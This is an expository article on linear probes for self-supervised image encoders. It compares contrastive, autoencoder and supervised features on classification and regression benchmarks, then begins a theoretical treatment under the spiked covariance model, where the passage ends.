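# Linear probes on self-supervised representations and the link from feature recovery to downstream regression

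## Linear probes, self-supervised training and core features

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself, such as filling in the hidden part of a photograph or matching two altered copies of the same photograph. After training, researchers keep the encoder, a function that turns an input such as an image into a vector of numbers. The vector is the input's representation, and each number in it is a feature. To judge the representation, researchers usually freeze the encoder (they stop changing its weights) and fit a linear predictor, called a linear probe, on its features for a labelled task.

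Researchers often treat a good probe score as evidence that the encoder has captured the signal that matters in the data. They also tend to expect an encoder that has captured this signal to support good predictions. Both inferences are plausible, but neither follows from the other. The difference between them matters most in regression, where the probe predicts a quantity rather than a category.

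### Linear regression on frozen features

Write $f$ for the encoder and $f(x)$ for the $p$ features of an input $x$. Given $n$ labelled examples, stack their features into a matrix $Z$ with one row per example, and their targets into a vector $y$. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, write the linear probe as

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\|y-Z\beta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2 .$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary least squares. With $\lambda>0$ it is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The ridge solution has a closed form, $\hat\beta=(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top y$, and it exists even when there are more features than labelled examples, a case in which plain least squares has infinitely many solutions and no way to choose among them. (The formula has no intercept, so one centres the features and targets first.)

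The fit minimises error on the examples at hand. What anyone cares about is the error on a new example, the expected squared error

$$R(\beta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\beta^\top f(x))^2\big],$$

and the score on held-out test data is an estimate of it. Because squared error comes in the units of the target, researchers often rescale it to R-squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} .$$

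An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. On held-out data, R-squared can fall below 0.

### Core features and excess risk

Core features are the few quantities on which the target depends. For example, if the task is to predict how far a dog in a park stood from the camera, the core features include the dog's height in the frame and the point where its paws meet the ground. The grass, the clouds and the grain of the camera sensor also vary between photographs, but they are unrelated to the distance. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in this sense and gives grass and sky as examples of noise. It formalizes the distinction with the spiked covariance model, in which each input is a low-dimensional signal plus noise that is independent across coordinates.

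Which features are core depends on the target. If the task were to predict rain from the same photographs, the clouds would be core and the dog would be irrelevant. An encoder is trained before anyone has named a target, so calling some features core means guessing what people will want to predict later.

Feature recovery is how closely the learned features span the core ones. To express its effect on prediction, theorists use excess risk, a predictor's expected error minus the error of some stated reference. In the regression setting of Ji and colleagues it is, for a given encoder,

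$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\inf_{w}\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w^\top f(x))^2\big]-\inf_{w}\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w^\top f^\star(x))^2\big],$$

where $f^\star$ is an encoder that projects the input onto exactly the true core directions. Both encoders get the best possible probe weights, as if labels were unlimited. The difference therefore reflects the encoder alone and not a shortage of labelled data.

R-squared and excess risk can give different impressions of the same encoder. Suppose the target has variance 4, the reference encoder reaches an error of 1, and the trained encoder reaches 1.5. The trained encoder's R-squared is 0.625, which looks mediocre, but the reference reaches only 0.75, and the excess risk is 0.5. Computing this kind of excess risk requires knowing the core features, which is possible in theorems and simulations. On real photographs, an experimenter usually has only the raw error or R-squared.

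### Training an encoder without labels

Contrastive learning is the family of self-supervised methods with the most theory behind it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version called SimCLR. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two copies of each, altering every copy at random by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. These alterations are called augmentations, and the altered copies are called views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. The other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. The encoder maps each view to its features, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps those features to the space where the loss applies. Training adjusts both networks so that positive pairs are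 close together in that space and negatives are far apart. The experimenter then discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Let $u$ be the output for one view, $v_0$ the output for its positive partner and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ the outputs for $K$ negatives. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives,

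$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-\mathbb{E}[\log q],\qquad q=\frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau}+e^{c_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{c_K/\tau}} .$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v_i$, the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction $q$ is the probability of picking the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates, and the loss is small when $q$ is near 1. An encoder that gave every candidate the same similarity would have a loss of $\log(K+1)$, which is about 9.7 with SimCLR's 16,382 negatives.

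Only what the two views share can help answer this question, so the choice of augmentation matters. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photograph tend to have similar colours, and that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained with cropping alone can match views by colour and learn little else. Distorting the colours removes that shortcut. When they raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth of their default to the default itself, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

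An autoencoder works without pairs. It has an encoder that compresses the input to a short vector and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from it, and training minimises the difference between the original and the copy. If both halves are linear and the loss is squared error, the best encoder keeps the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method that finds the directions along which the data vary most. As Ji and colleagues put it in their review of this equivalence, the problem is

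$$\min_{W_{\mathrm{AE}},\,W_{\mathrm{DE}}}\;\frac1n\,\|X-W_{\mathrm{DE}}W_{\mathrm{AE}}X\|_F^2 ,$$

with the centred data in the columns of $X$, the encoder in $W_{\mathrm{AE}}$ and the decoder in $W_{\mathrm{DE}}$. A linear autoencoder therefore favours whatever varies most. If the light on the grass varies more than the dog does, the grass gets the features. Modern autoencoders are nonlinear and often have a harder job: the masked autoencoder of *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) has to reconstruct an image after random masking has removed three quarters of its patches.

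Many other methods also make the features of two views agree but use no negatives. Together with contrastive learning, they make up the joint-embedding methods. Without negatives, an encoder could achieve perfect agreement by returning the same vector for every input. This failure is called collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid it. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) trains one network to predict the features that a second network computes from another view, where the second network is a slow-moving average of the first. *ViTAMINS* (2026) calls it surprising that such schemes escape collapse at all. The method in *VICReg* (2021) is easier to understand. Its loss has one term for the squared distance between the two views' features, one that penalises any feature whose standard deviation across the batch drops below 1, and one that penalises covariance between different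 features, so that they do not all carry the same information. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA goes further and pushes the whole distribution of features towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

### The linear evaluation protocol

Linear evaluation is a standard test that uses a linear probe to assess an encoder trained without labels. The experimenter freezes the trained encoder, fits a linear predictor on labelled training data and reports the score on held-out data. The labelled data may come from a different dataset than the one used to train the encoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a typical case, with an encoder trained on ImageNet and a probe fitted on the training images of the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset and scored on its evaluation images. The predictor is usually a logistic regression, which outputs class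 probabilities, and the score is accuracy. A regression version uses ridge regression and squared error instead, but is otherwise the same. Much of what researchers know about probes comes from classification, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to regression.

Researchers fitted linear classifiers on frozen features before these classifiers were called "probes". *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) cites uses of the protocol from 2014 onwards. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the clearest early rationale. Alain and Bengio wanted to see what happens inside ordinary supervised networks, so they fitted a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an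 image classifier, probe error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block of layers.

A deeper layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, but it can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio argued that a probe measures how usable the information is rather than how much there is. They gave the example of a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not recognize the lion from it.

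Self-supervised researchers also had practical reasons to like the test. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a survey of audio methods, attributes the protocol's popularity to the downstream model's small influence on the result. The test also takes very little compute. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2023), an astronomy paper, points out that researchers can run it repeatedly during training to monitor progress, but that the result does not represent the accuracy a finished system would reach.

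Other protocols relax the restrictions. Fine-tuning trains the encoder along with the predictor. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, treat it as a test of how well the encoder's weights serve as a starting point, whereas a probe tests what can be predicted from the features as they are. Nearest-neighbour evaluation fits no weights. It predicts by taking a vote or an average over the labelled examples whose features are closest to those of the new input. A nonlinear probe keeps the encoder frozen and puts a small network on top. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports results for both linear probes and attentive probes, which learn how much weight to give each image patch.

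The choice of evaluation protocol can change which encoder looks best. A linear probe on the masked autoencoder reached 73.5% on ImageNet, and fine-tuning the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised that to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored higher than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe but lower with one or more blocks fine-tuned. In speech, van den Oord and colleagues classified phonemes with 64.6% accuracy using a linear classifier and 72.5% after adding one hidden layer. In both cases the encoder held useful information that no linear predictor could extract.

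How closely linear-probe rankings match those from other protocols depends on what is being compared. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 image encoders under several protocols. Linear and nearest-neighbour rankings on ImageNet were almost identical after feature normalisation, with a correlation of 0.99, and linear probing was on average the best predictor of rankings on other image datasets (0.85). Major and colleagues found less agreement in time series. With one pretraining collection, LeJEPA had the best linear-probe accuracy on five of nine classification datasets, but the best accuracy on only two after fine-tuning. Linear probes therefore seem reasonably reliable for comparing image classifiers, but these results do not establish what a probe reveals about the underlying features.

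Probing an untrained copy of the network helps with that, though experimenters often leave out this control. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%, so some of a probe's success can come from the architecture. Major and colleagues therefore compare every frozen encoder with an untrained copy of the same design.

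### Three claims about recovery and prediction

The literature on probes mixes up three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Self-supervised training recovers the core features.
2. Recovering the core features lowers regression error.
3. A low probe error shows that the encoder has recovered the core features.

The claim that training recovers the core features concerns the training method and the data, and involves no labels. Theorists often state it in terms of latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate an input, such as an object's position or colour. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that when the latent variables are independent Gaussians and the views differ in a particular way, an encoder that fully minimises the LeJEPA loss recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection.

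Whether recovery lowers regression error also depends on the target. Ji and colleagues proved a bound on excess risk for targets that are linear in the core features. With a nonlinear target, a linear probe can fail even when recovery is complete. Suppose an encoder returns the dog's exact horizontal position, measured from the centre of the frame, and the positions are distributed symmetrically about the centre. A linear probe on that one feature can predict the position perfectly, but it can predict the square of the position no better than guessing the average.

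The reverse inference, from low probe error to recovery, is the one experimenters rely on most, because they can measure probe error. Klindt and colleagues remark that the implicit question behind every linear probe is whether the model has a linear representation of the latent variables. Low error on one target cannot answer that for all of them. An encoder that kept the dog's position but lost its size would still score perfectly on a position probe. Testing every latent variable would detect such losses, but low error on all of them still wouldn't show that the encoder had learned them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can also read off the latent variables from a random encoder with enough features, which has learned nothing about them.

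## How self-supervised and supervised features compare under linear evaluation

Researchers who say that self-supervised features match or beat supervised ones may be referring to either of two experiments. The first compares a linear probe on self-supervised features with a network of the same design, trained end to end with labels for the same task. The second takes two frozen encoders, one trained with labels and one without, and fits the same kind of probe to each on new tasks.

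The single-task experiment favors the supervised network. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so supervised training shapes all the features below it for the same classes used in the test. The self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, although its probe does use them, usually all 1.28 million on ImageNet. Neither encoder has an advantage on a new task, so transfer is the better test of whether features are useful beyond the task that produced them.

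### MoCo under a linear probe and after fine-tuning

Ji and colleagues open their paper by stating that contrastive learning "even outperforms its supervised counterpart". Among the works they cite for its practical benefits is *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019). MoCo, the method in that paper, had not beaten supervised learning under a linear probe, although the theory Ji and colleagues develop concerns linear predictors on frozen features.

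MoCo is a contrastive method that uses the InfoNCE loss. It takes its negatives from a queue of 65,536 feature vectors from recent batches, whereas SimCLR uses only the current batch. A second encoder computes the queued features. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, which keeps old and new entries comparable.

A linear probe on MoCo's ResNet-50 features reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while the same network trained from scratch with labels reached 76.5%. Making the encoder four times as wide, which increased it from 24 million to 375 million parameters, raised the probe's accuracy to 68.6%, still about 8 points below the supervised ResNet-50.

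All of MoCo's wins over supervised pretraining came after fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues started detection and segmentation systems from either MoCo weights or supervised ImageNet weights, then trained them further with labels. The systems that started from MoCo did better on seven tasks. On the PASCAL VOC detection benchmark, average precision rose from 53.5 with supervised weights to 55.9 with MoCo, and from 58.8 to 62.6 under a stricter rule for how closely a predicted box must fit the object. With a different version of the detector, the gain in average precision was only 0.6 points. On dense pose estimation, which maps the pixels of a person onto a model of the body's surface, the score rose from 48.3 to 50.1.

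The amount of pretraining data also mattered for at least one of the seven tasks. On LVIS, a segmentation dataset with about 1,000 categories, MoCo was 0.3 points behind the supervised weights when pretrained on ImageNet and 0.5 points ahead when pretrained on almost a billion Instagram photographs. On VOC semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, it was at least 0.8 points behind with either dataset.

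These gains are real, and they matter more than a probe score for building a detector. But they don't show that a linear predictor can extract more information from MoCo's frozen features than from supervised ones.

Every comparison of this kind also depends on the settings used to train the probe. He and colleagues found that a learning rate of 30 worked best for the probe on MoCo's features, compared with 0.1 for training the whole network from scratch. They took this as a sign that MoCo's features can differ greatly in magnitude from supervised ones. Reusing settings chosen for supervised features would probably have given MoCo too low a score.

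### Catching up on ImageNet

SimCLR narrowed the gap a few months later. Its probe reached 69.3% with a ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a version four times as wide. Chen and colleagues noted that the wider network matched a supervised ResNet-50, though it has 375 million parameters and the ResNet-50 has 24 million. A supervised version of the wider network reached 78.3%, 1.8 points above SimCLR. The gap at the standard width was 7 points, which fits the paper's observation that contrastive learning gains more from larger networks than supervised learning does.

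*Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) reported the first probe to beat supervised baselines across a range of ResNet designs. Its method, ReLICv2, combines a contrastive loss with a term that penalises the encoder when an image's similarities to other images change with the augmentation. ReLICv2 also uses several large crops and two small ones, where most methods use two views. It sometimes removes the background, using a network trained without labels to separate foreground from background.

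That last step assumes that certain features are core. The assumption works for a target such as the object's class, but not for predicting rain, because the mask would remove the clouds.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for linear probes on the three methods' features and for the same architecture trained with labels. The figures come from He and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Tomasev and colleagues.

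| Method | Encoder | Linear probe (%) | Trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 76.5 |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50, 4× width | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| ReLICv2 | ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| ReLICv2 | ResNet-50, 2× width | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| ReLICv2 | ResNet-50, 4× width | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| ReLICv2 | ResNet-152 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| ReLICv2 | ResNet-200, 2× width | 80.6 | 80.1 |

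ReLICv2's lead ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 points across the seven designs its developers tested. The choice of supervised recipe can matter as much. Chen and colleagues varied only the augmentations and the number of epochs (passes over the training data), and the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 moved between 75.2% and 76.7%. Wightman and colleagues had also published a stronger recipe for the supervised ResNet-50 in 2021, but Tomasev and colleagues left it for future work, saying they wanted a like-for-like comparison. So by 2022 a probe on self-supervised features had matched ordinary supervised training of the same ResNet, but it is much less clear whether it had overtaken the best supervised training.

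Whether self-supervised features matched supervised ones also depended on the pretraining images. ImageNet is balanced across its classes, and most of its images show one object in a typical view, so an encoder that never uses the labels still benefits from how the images were chosen. Tomasev and colleagues repeated the pretraining on JFT-300M, a larger and less curated collection of 300 million images. The ResNet-50 probe then reached 71.4% on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% after pretraining on ImageNet, even though the JFT-300M pretraining ran for the equivalent of 5,000 ImageNet epochs.

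### Transfer to new classification tasks

Chen and colleagues ran an early comparison of how well SimCLR and supervised encoders transfer. They froze each encoder and fitted a logistic regression on each of 12 image datasets, tuning the penalty on large weights separately for every encoder and dataset. The supervised encoders used the same augmentations as SimCLR and also trained for 1,000 epochs.

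With the standard ResNet-50, linear probes on supervised features scored higher than those on SimCLR features on all 12 datasets. The margin was large where classes differ in fine detail, such as car models (66.7% against 50.3%) and bird species (53.7% against 37.4%), but very small on textures (74.9% against 74.5%). With the wider network, SimCLR scored higher on five datasets and the supervised encoder on seven, and the SimCLR paper reports no clear advantage for either.

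Methods developed over the next year changed this result. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 downloaded self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one on 11 of the same datasets. The best self-supervised probe beat the supervised probe on all but one, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. DeepCluster-v2, which groups images into clusters and uses the clusters as training targets, averaged 78.9%, against 73.8% for the supervised encoder, even though it scored 2 points lower on the ImageNet probe. The ImageNet probe favors the supervised network because that network was trained on ImageNet labels.

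Comparing the best of 13 self-supervised encoders with a single supervised one favors self-supervision, however. Only four of the 13 beat the supervised encoder on average, and the original MoCo did worse than it on all 11 datasets. Fine-tuning also shrank the lead from about 5 points to 1.

The supervised baseline may help explain why these two studies reached different conclusions with nearly the same probing procedure. Ericsson and colleagues used the pretrained ResNet-50 from PyTorch, which had trained for 120 epochs, while the self-supervised encoders had trained for 200 to 1,000. On the cars dataset, its features scored 44.9%, more than 20 points below the 66.7% that Chen and colleagues obtained from their own supervised ResNet-50. SimCLR's score differed much less between the two papers (43.7% and 50.3%). The best self-supervised result on cars, 58.6%, is 13.7 points above Ericsson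 and colleagues' supervised baseline but 8.1 points below Chen and colleagues'.

The longer training with stronger augmentation is the most likely explanation, though comparing scores across papers is risky. Chen and colleagues reported that this recipe improved the supervised encoder's transfer on several datasets but not its ImageNet accuracy. A supervised network chosen for its ImageNet score may therefore be a weak baseline on other tasks.

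The number of labels can also reverse the ranking. Ericsson and colleagues tested the encoders with five classes at a time and 20 labelled images per class. With so few labels, they used a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average feature vector is closest. In this test, the supervised encoder scored best on eight of ten everyday datasets, including 82.7% on cars against 71.0% for the best self-supervised encoder. On data unlike ImageNet, such as satellite images, several self-supervised encoders were ahead again, with the best scoring 92.0% against 88.4% for the supervised encoder. Training on ImageNet's labels seems to arrange the features so that classes resembling ImageNet's form compact groups, which a few examples are enough to locate.

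#### A matched pair over the course of training

Downloaded encoders differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what the labels contributed. To control for these differences, Karthik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning*, trained two ResNet-18s on ImageNet, one with InfoNCE and the other with the labels. Both trained for 200 epochs with the same augmentations and optimiser settings.

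At the end of training the contrastive encoder gave the better probe on all seven transfer datasets, often by a wide margin: 89.4% against 63.6% on flowers, and 60.8% against 47.4% on textures. On ImageNet itself the supervised encoder led by 47.8% to 44.4%. The supervised encoder had also led on the transfer datasets for the first few epochs, but the contrastive one had overtaken it everywhere by epoch 15. After that, the supervised encoder's transfer accuracy sometimes fell while pretraining continued. Karthik and colleagues suggest that features which suit ImageNet's classes drift away from what other tasks need. (Islam and colleagues found a related problem with supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose the positive pairs.)

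This is almost the opposite of the SimCLR result, in which supervised features did better on all 12 datasets at the standard width. On a dataset of aircraft models, the contrastive ResNet-18 of Karthik and colleagues scored 50.0%, close to the 50.3% that SimCLR scored with the larger ResNet-50. The corresponding supervised encoders scored 29.1% and 61.0%, so nearly all of the disagreement on that dataset comes from the supervised scores.

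Several choices could have hurt the supervised encoder in the matched pair:

- The probe read the layer before the final pooling step, which has 25,088 features per image, although the aircraft dataset has only 3,334 training images.
- It used one learning rate and one weight penalty for every encoder and dataset. MoCo's learning rate of 30 shows how badly a setting that suits one encoder can suit another.
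- The augmentations were ones that researchers had tuned for contrastive learning. In the SimCLR experiments, adding colour distortion and blur lowered a supervised ResNet-50 from 76.5% to 75.3% after 90 epochs, and the loss disappeared only with much longer training.

Using identical settings for both encoders favours whichever method the settings came from. This makes the size of the contrastive ResNet-18's advantage hard to trust, though it doesn't show that the advantage is an artefact.

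Karthik and colleagues also found that the supervised encoder did better on two tests, Waterbirds and ImageNet-C. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land, and the test images break this link. The probe on supervised features was more accurate on images where bird and background clashed. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes of contrast, to ImageNet's validation images. On a measure of how much accuracy a model loses to the corruptions, where lower is better, the supervised encoder scored 91.1% and the contrastive one 95.4%.

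The authors' explanation is that supervised training produces features centred on the object, while contrastive training keeps more of the whole scene. If so, Waterbirds illustrates a drawback of doing so. The features describe the background as well as the bird, and the probe can use both because both predict the label in the data used to fit it. Even when a representation recovers the core features, a probe can rely on nuisance features that correlate with the target in the labelled data.

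Results from later encoders suggest that training without labels doesn't have to bring this disadvantage. Tomasev and colleagues tested ResNet-50 probes on ImageNet-C and measured accuracies of 31.1% for SimCLR, 40.9% for the supervised baseline and 44.8% for ReLICv2, which removes backgrounds during training. ReLICv2 and the supervised encoder scored within a point of each other on photographs of objects in unusual positions and on artistic renditions. In ordinary transfer, ReLICv2 was the best of the encoders compared on seven of 11 tasks, with an average relative improvement of over 5% on the supervised baseline.

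### DINOv3 and image-text encoders

These studies are now dated. They used ResNets with at most a few hundred million parameters, and most pretrained them on ImageNet. By 2025 the leading self-supervised image encoder, which *DINOv3* (2025) introduced, had 7 billion parameters. Its strongest rivals were image-text encoders rather than classifiers trained on labelled images. Image-text encoders train by matching photographs to their captions, which serve as loose labels that already accompany the pictures.

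On ImageNet, a linear probe on DINOv3 scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than probes on SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two of the best image-text encoders. The three scored about the same on two alternative ImageNet test sets, one with new photographs and one with corrected labels. On two collections of deliberately difficult photographs, DINOv3 beat SigLIP 2 and scored slightly below Perception Encoder. It was also the most robust encoder in the comparison on ImageNet-C, where the contrastive ResNet-18 had done worse than its supervised counterpart. Much of this parity was new in 2025, since DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scored 13 points lower than DINOv3 on ObjectNet, one of the difficult collections.

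*DINOv3* lists results from earlier work for purely supervised encoders. The largest of these encoders, ViT-22B, has 22 billion parameters and was trained to classify billions of labelled images. It reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet, but the image-text encoders now exceed it on the difficult photographs. We can't use these figures to rank DINOv3 directly against ViT-22B because the evaluation protocols differ.

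Probe tuning still affects accuracy at this scale. The DINOv3 team released an ImageNet probe only for the largest model and gave accuracy figures for the smaller ones. *CanViT* (2026) describes new linear probes on five smaller DINOv3 encoders, with the learning rate, weight penalty and length of training chosen separately for each. All five matched or exceeded the best official score on the test set with corrected labels, although the encoders were unchanged. When two encoders differ by less than a point under a linear probe, as DINOv3 and its rivals do on ImageNet, the difference may come from how the probes were fitted.

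### Regression on frozen features

Everything so far concerns classification. In regression, the comparison between self-supervised and supervised features comes out differently.

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) provides the cleanest test because it runs both classification and regression tasks on the same frozen encoders. All the encoders are ResNet-50s, and the self-supervised ones use MoCo-v2. The three classification tasks use datasets of everyday objects, with logistic regression as the probe. The three regression tasks use ridge regression to predict the positions of facial landmarks in 300W and CelebA and body joints in Leeds Sports Pose. The researchers chose the ridge penalty from 45 values by cross-validation. In the table, the first three result columns show accuracy and the last three show R-squared.

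| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Supervised | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| MoCo-v2, usual augmentations | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| MoCo-v2, crops and flips only | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| MoCo-v2, colour changes and blur only | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

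The supervised encoder has the highest accuracy on all three classification tasks but does worse than ordinary MoCo-v2 on all three regression tasks. On 300W it does worse than a network with random weights. This is probably because an object's name doesn't depend on where its parts are in the frame, so training on names doesn't require a network to keep positions in a form that a linear predictor can use.

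The advantage of self-supervised features also depends on the augmentations used in training. When Ericsson and Gouk trained MoCo-v2 with only crops and flips, which teach the encoder to ignore position, its R-squared on 300W dropped to 0.17, the same as the supervised encoder's. When they used only colour changes and blur, it rose to 0.68. The choice of augmentations changed R-squared more than the choice between supervised and self-supervised training did, though the colour-and-blur encoder recognised flowers very poorly.

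They also concatenated the features of all three MoCo-v2 encoders, and the probe then reached 0.65 on 300W and 0.68 on CelebA. Because a linear probe can improve just from having more features, they ran a control with three encoders that all used the usual augmentations. It reached 0.52 on 300W and 0.67 on CelebA. Nearly all of the improvement over a single ordinary encoder on CelebA therefore came from having more features, while on 300W the mix of encoders also mattered. The best pose probe reached an R-squared of only 0.33, so a linear predictor on any of these features left at least two thirds of the variance in joint positions unexplained.

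The larger benchmark by Ericsson and colleagues included one regression task, predicting which way each visible surface in a room faces. The predictor on the frozen encoder was a multi-layer network, not a linear probe. Nine of the 13 self-supervised encoders had a lower mean error than the supervised encoder, while four of the 13 beat it on the classification average. The best, SimCLR-v2, had a mean error of 28.8 degrees, against 33.5 for the supervised encoder.

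SeLa-v2 was the worst, at 39.6 degrees. It and SimCLR-v2 were at opposite ends of the regression ranking, even though their linear probe accuracies on ImageNet were almost identical (71.8% for SeLa-v2 and 71.7% for SimCLR-v2). Across all the encoders, ImageNet accuracy predicted the mean surface error only weakly (a correlation of 0.34).

Karthik and colleagues ran a test that falls between classification and regression. They took photographs of toys under controlled conditions, with 48,600 labelled training images, and used a probe to classify the camera's elevation into nine levels and the lighting into six. The contrastive encoder beat its supervised counterpart by 16 points on elevation and 24 on lighting. It also did better at identifying the toy, but both encoders were close to the maximum on that task, so that gap is hard to compare with the other two.

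#### Depth

Depth estimation is a regression task in which the target is the distance from the camera to each point in the image. *DINOv3* reports results for a linear predictor on the frozen features of each image patch. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, the root mean squared error was 0.309 for DINOv3, 0.494 for SigLIP 2 and 0.590 for Perception Encoder. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the errors were 2.35, 3.27 and 4.12, respectively. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder had errors 40% to 90% higher than DINOv3's, although they were level with it or slightly ahead on ImageNet.

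DINOv3 is the largest of the three encoders, but other entries in the same comparison suggest that size explains only a small part of the difference. DINOv2, which is in the same size class as SigLIP 2, had an error of 0.372 on NYUv2. Web-DINO, a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters like DINOv3, had an error of 0.466, only a little better than SigLIP 2. Training data and method evidently mattered more than the number of parameters. Captions rarely indicate how far away things are, which may be why depth is harder to recover with a linear probe after image-text training.

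The depth comparison includes no encoder trained purely on class labels, so it doesn't show how DINOv3 would compare with one. The closest are AM-RADIOv2.5 and PEspatial, which learned partly by imitating Segment Anything, a model trained on a lot of labelled segmentation data. They reached 0.340 and 0.362 on NYUv2, close to DINOv3 and better than DINOv2, but both were worse than DINOv2 on KITTI. Supervision on object outlines thus seems to help with depth in a way that captions don't.

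#### Cardiac ejection fraction

A medical example shows how much depends on the predictor. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which cardiologists estimate from ultrasound videos. In *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation*, Majchrowska and Teare (2026) froze a small DINOv3 encoder trained on general photographs and added predictors of increasing complexity to mark the ventricle in each frame. A formula then converted the marked areas into an ejection fraction. Experts had traced the ventricle in only a few frames of each video, so labels were scarce in that sense.

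The mean absolute error in ejection fraction was 13.0 percentage points with a hand-designed rule in place of a trained predictor, and 9.65 with a small convolutional decoder trained on the traced frames. A U-Net, a standard segmentation network trained end to end with labels, had an error of 9.72. The frozen features with the decoder thus matched full supervision, and the 0.07-point difference is too small to call either one better. The U-Net's outlines overlapped slightly more with the experts' (0.915 against 0.906, where 1 is perfect), but its ejection fraction estimates were no more accurate.

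Majchrowska and Teare found that the small decoder recovered substantially more of the ventricle's structure than a linear probe did from the same features, so a strictly linear probe would have made the frozen encoder look worse. They also added trainable layers to the frozen DINOv3 encoder and trained them on unlabeled ultrasound, which reduced the error with the small decoder to 8.74, a point lower than the U-Net's. Networks that predicted the ejection fraction directly, without first outlining the ventricle, were even more accurate.

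## Recovering the core features: contrastive training and autoencoders

Measuring recovery requires knowing the core features, which were unknown in all the experiments above. Theorists therefore generate their own data. They choose a signal, add noise, train an encoder on the result, and check how close the learned directions are to the true ones.

Ji and colleagues proved that a contrastive encoder recovers the signal under conditions in which an autoencoder loses a fixed share of it. The theorems below follow the December 2021 version of their paper. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they narrowed the claim to "standard autoencoders" and "in-domain downstream tasks". The word "standard" is needed because the result does not apply to some autoencoders with masked inputs.

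### The spiked covariance model

In the spiked covariance model, an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates is

$$x=U^\star z+\xi,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z)=\nu^2 I_r,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\xi)=\operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_d^2).$$

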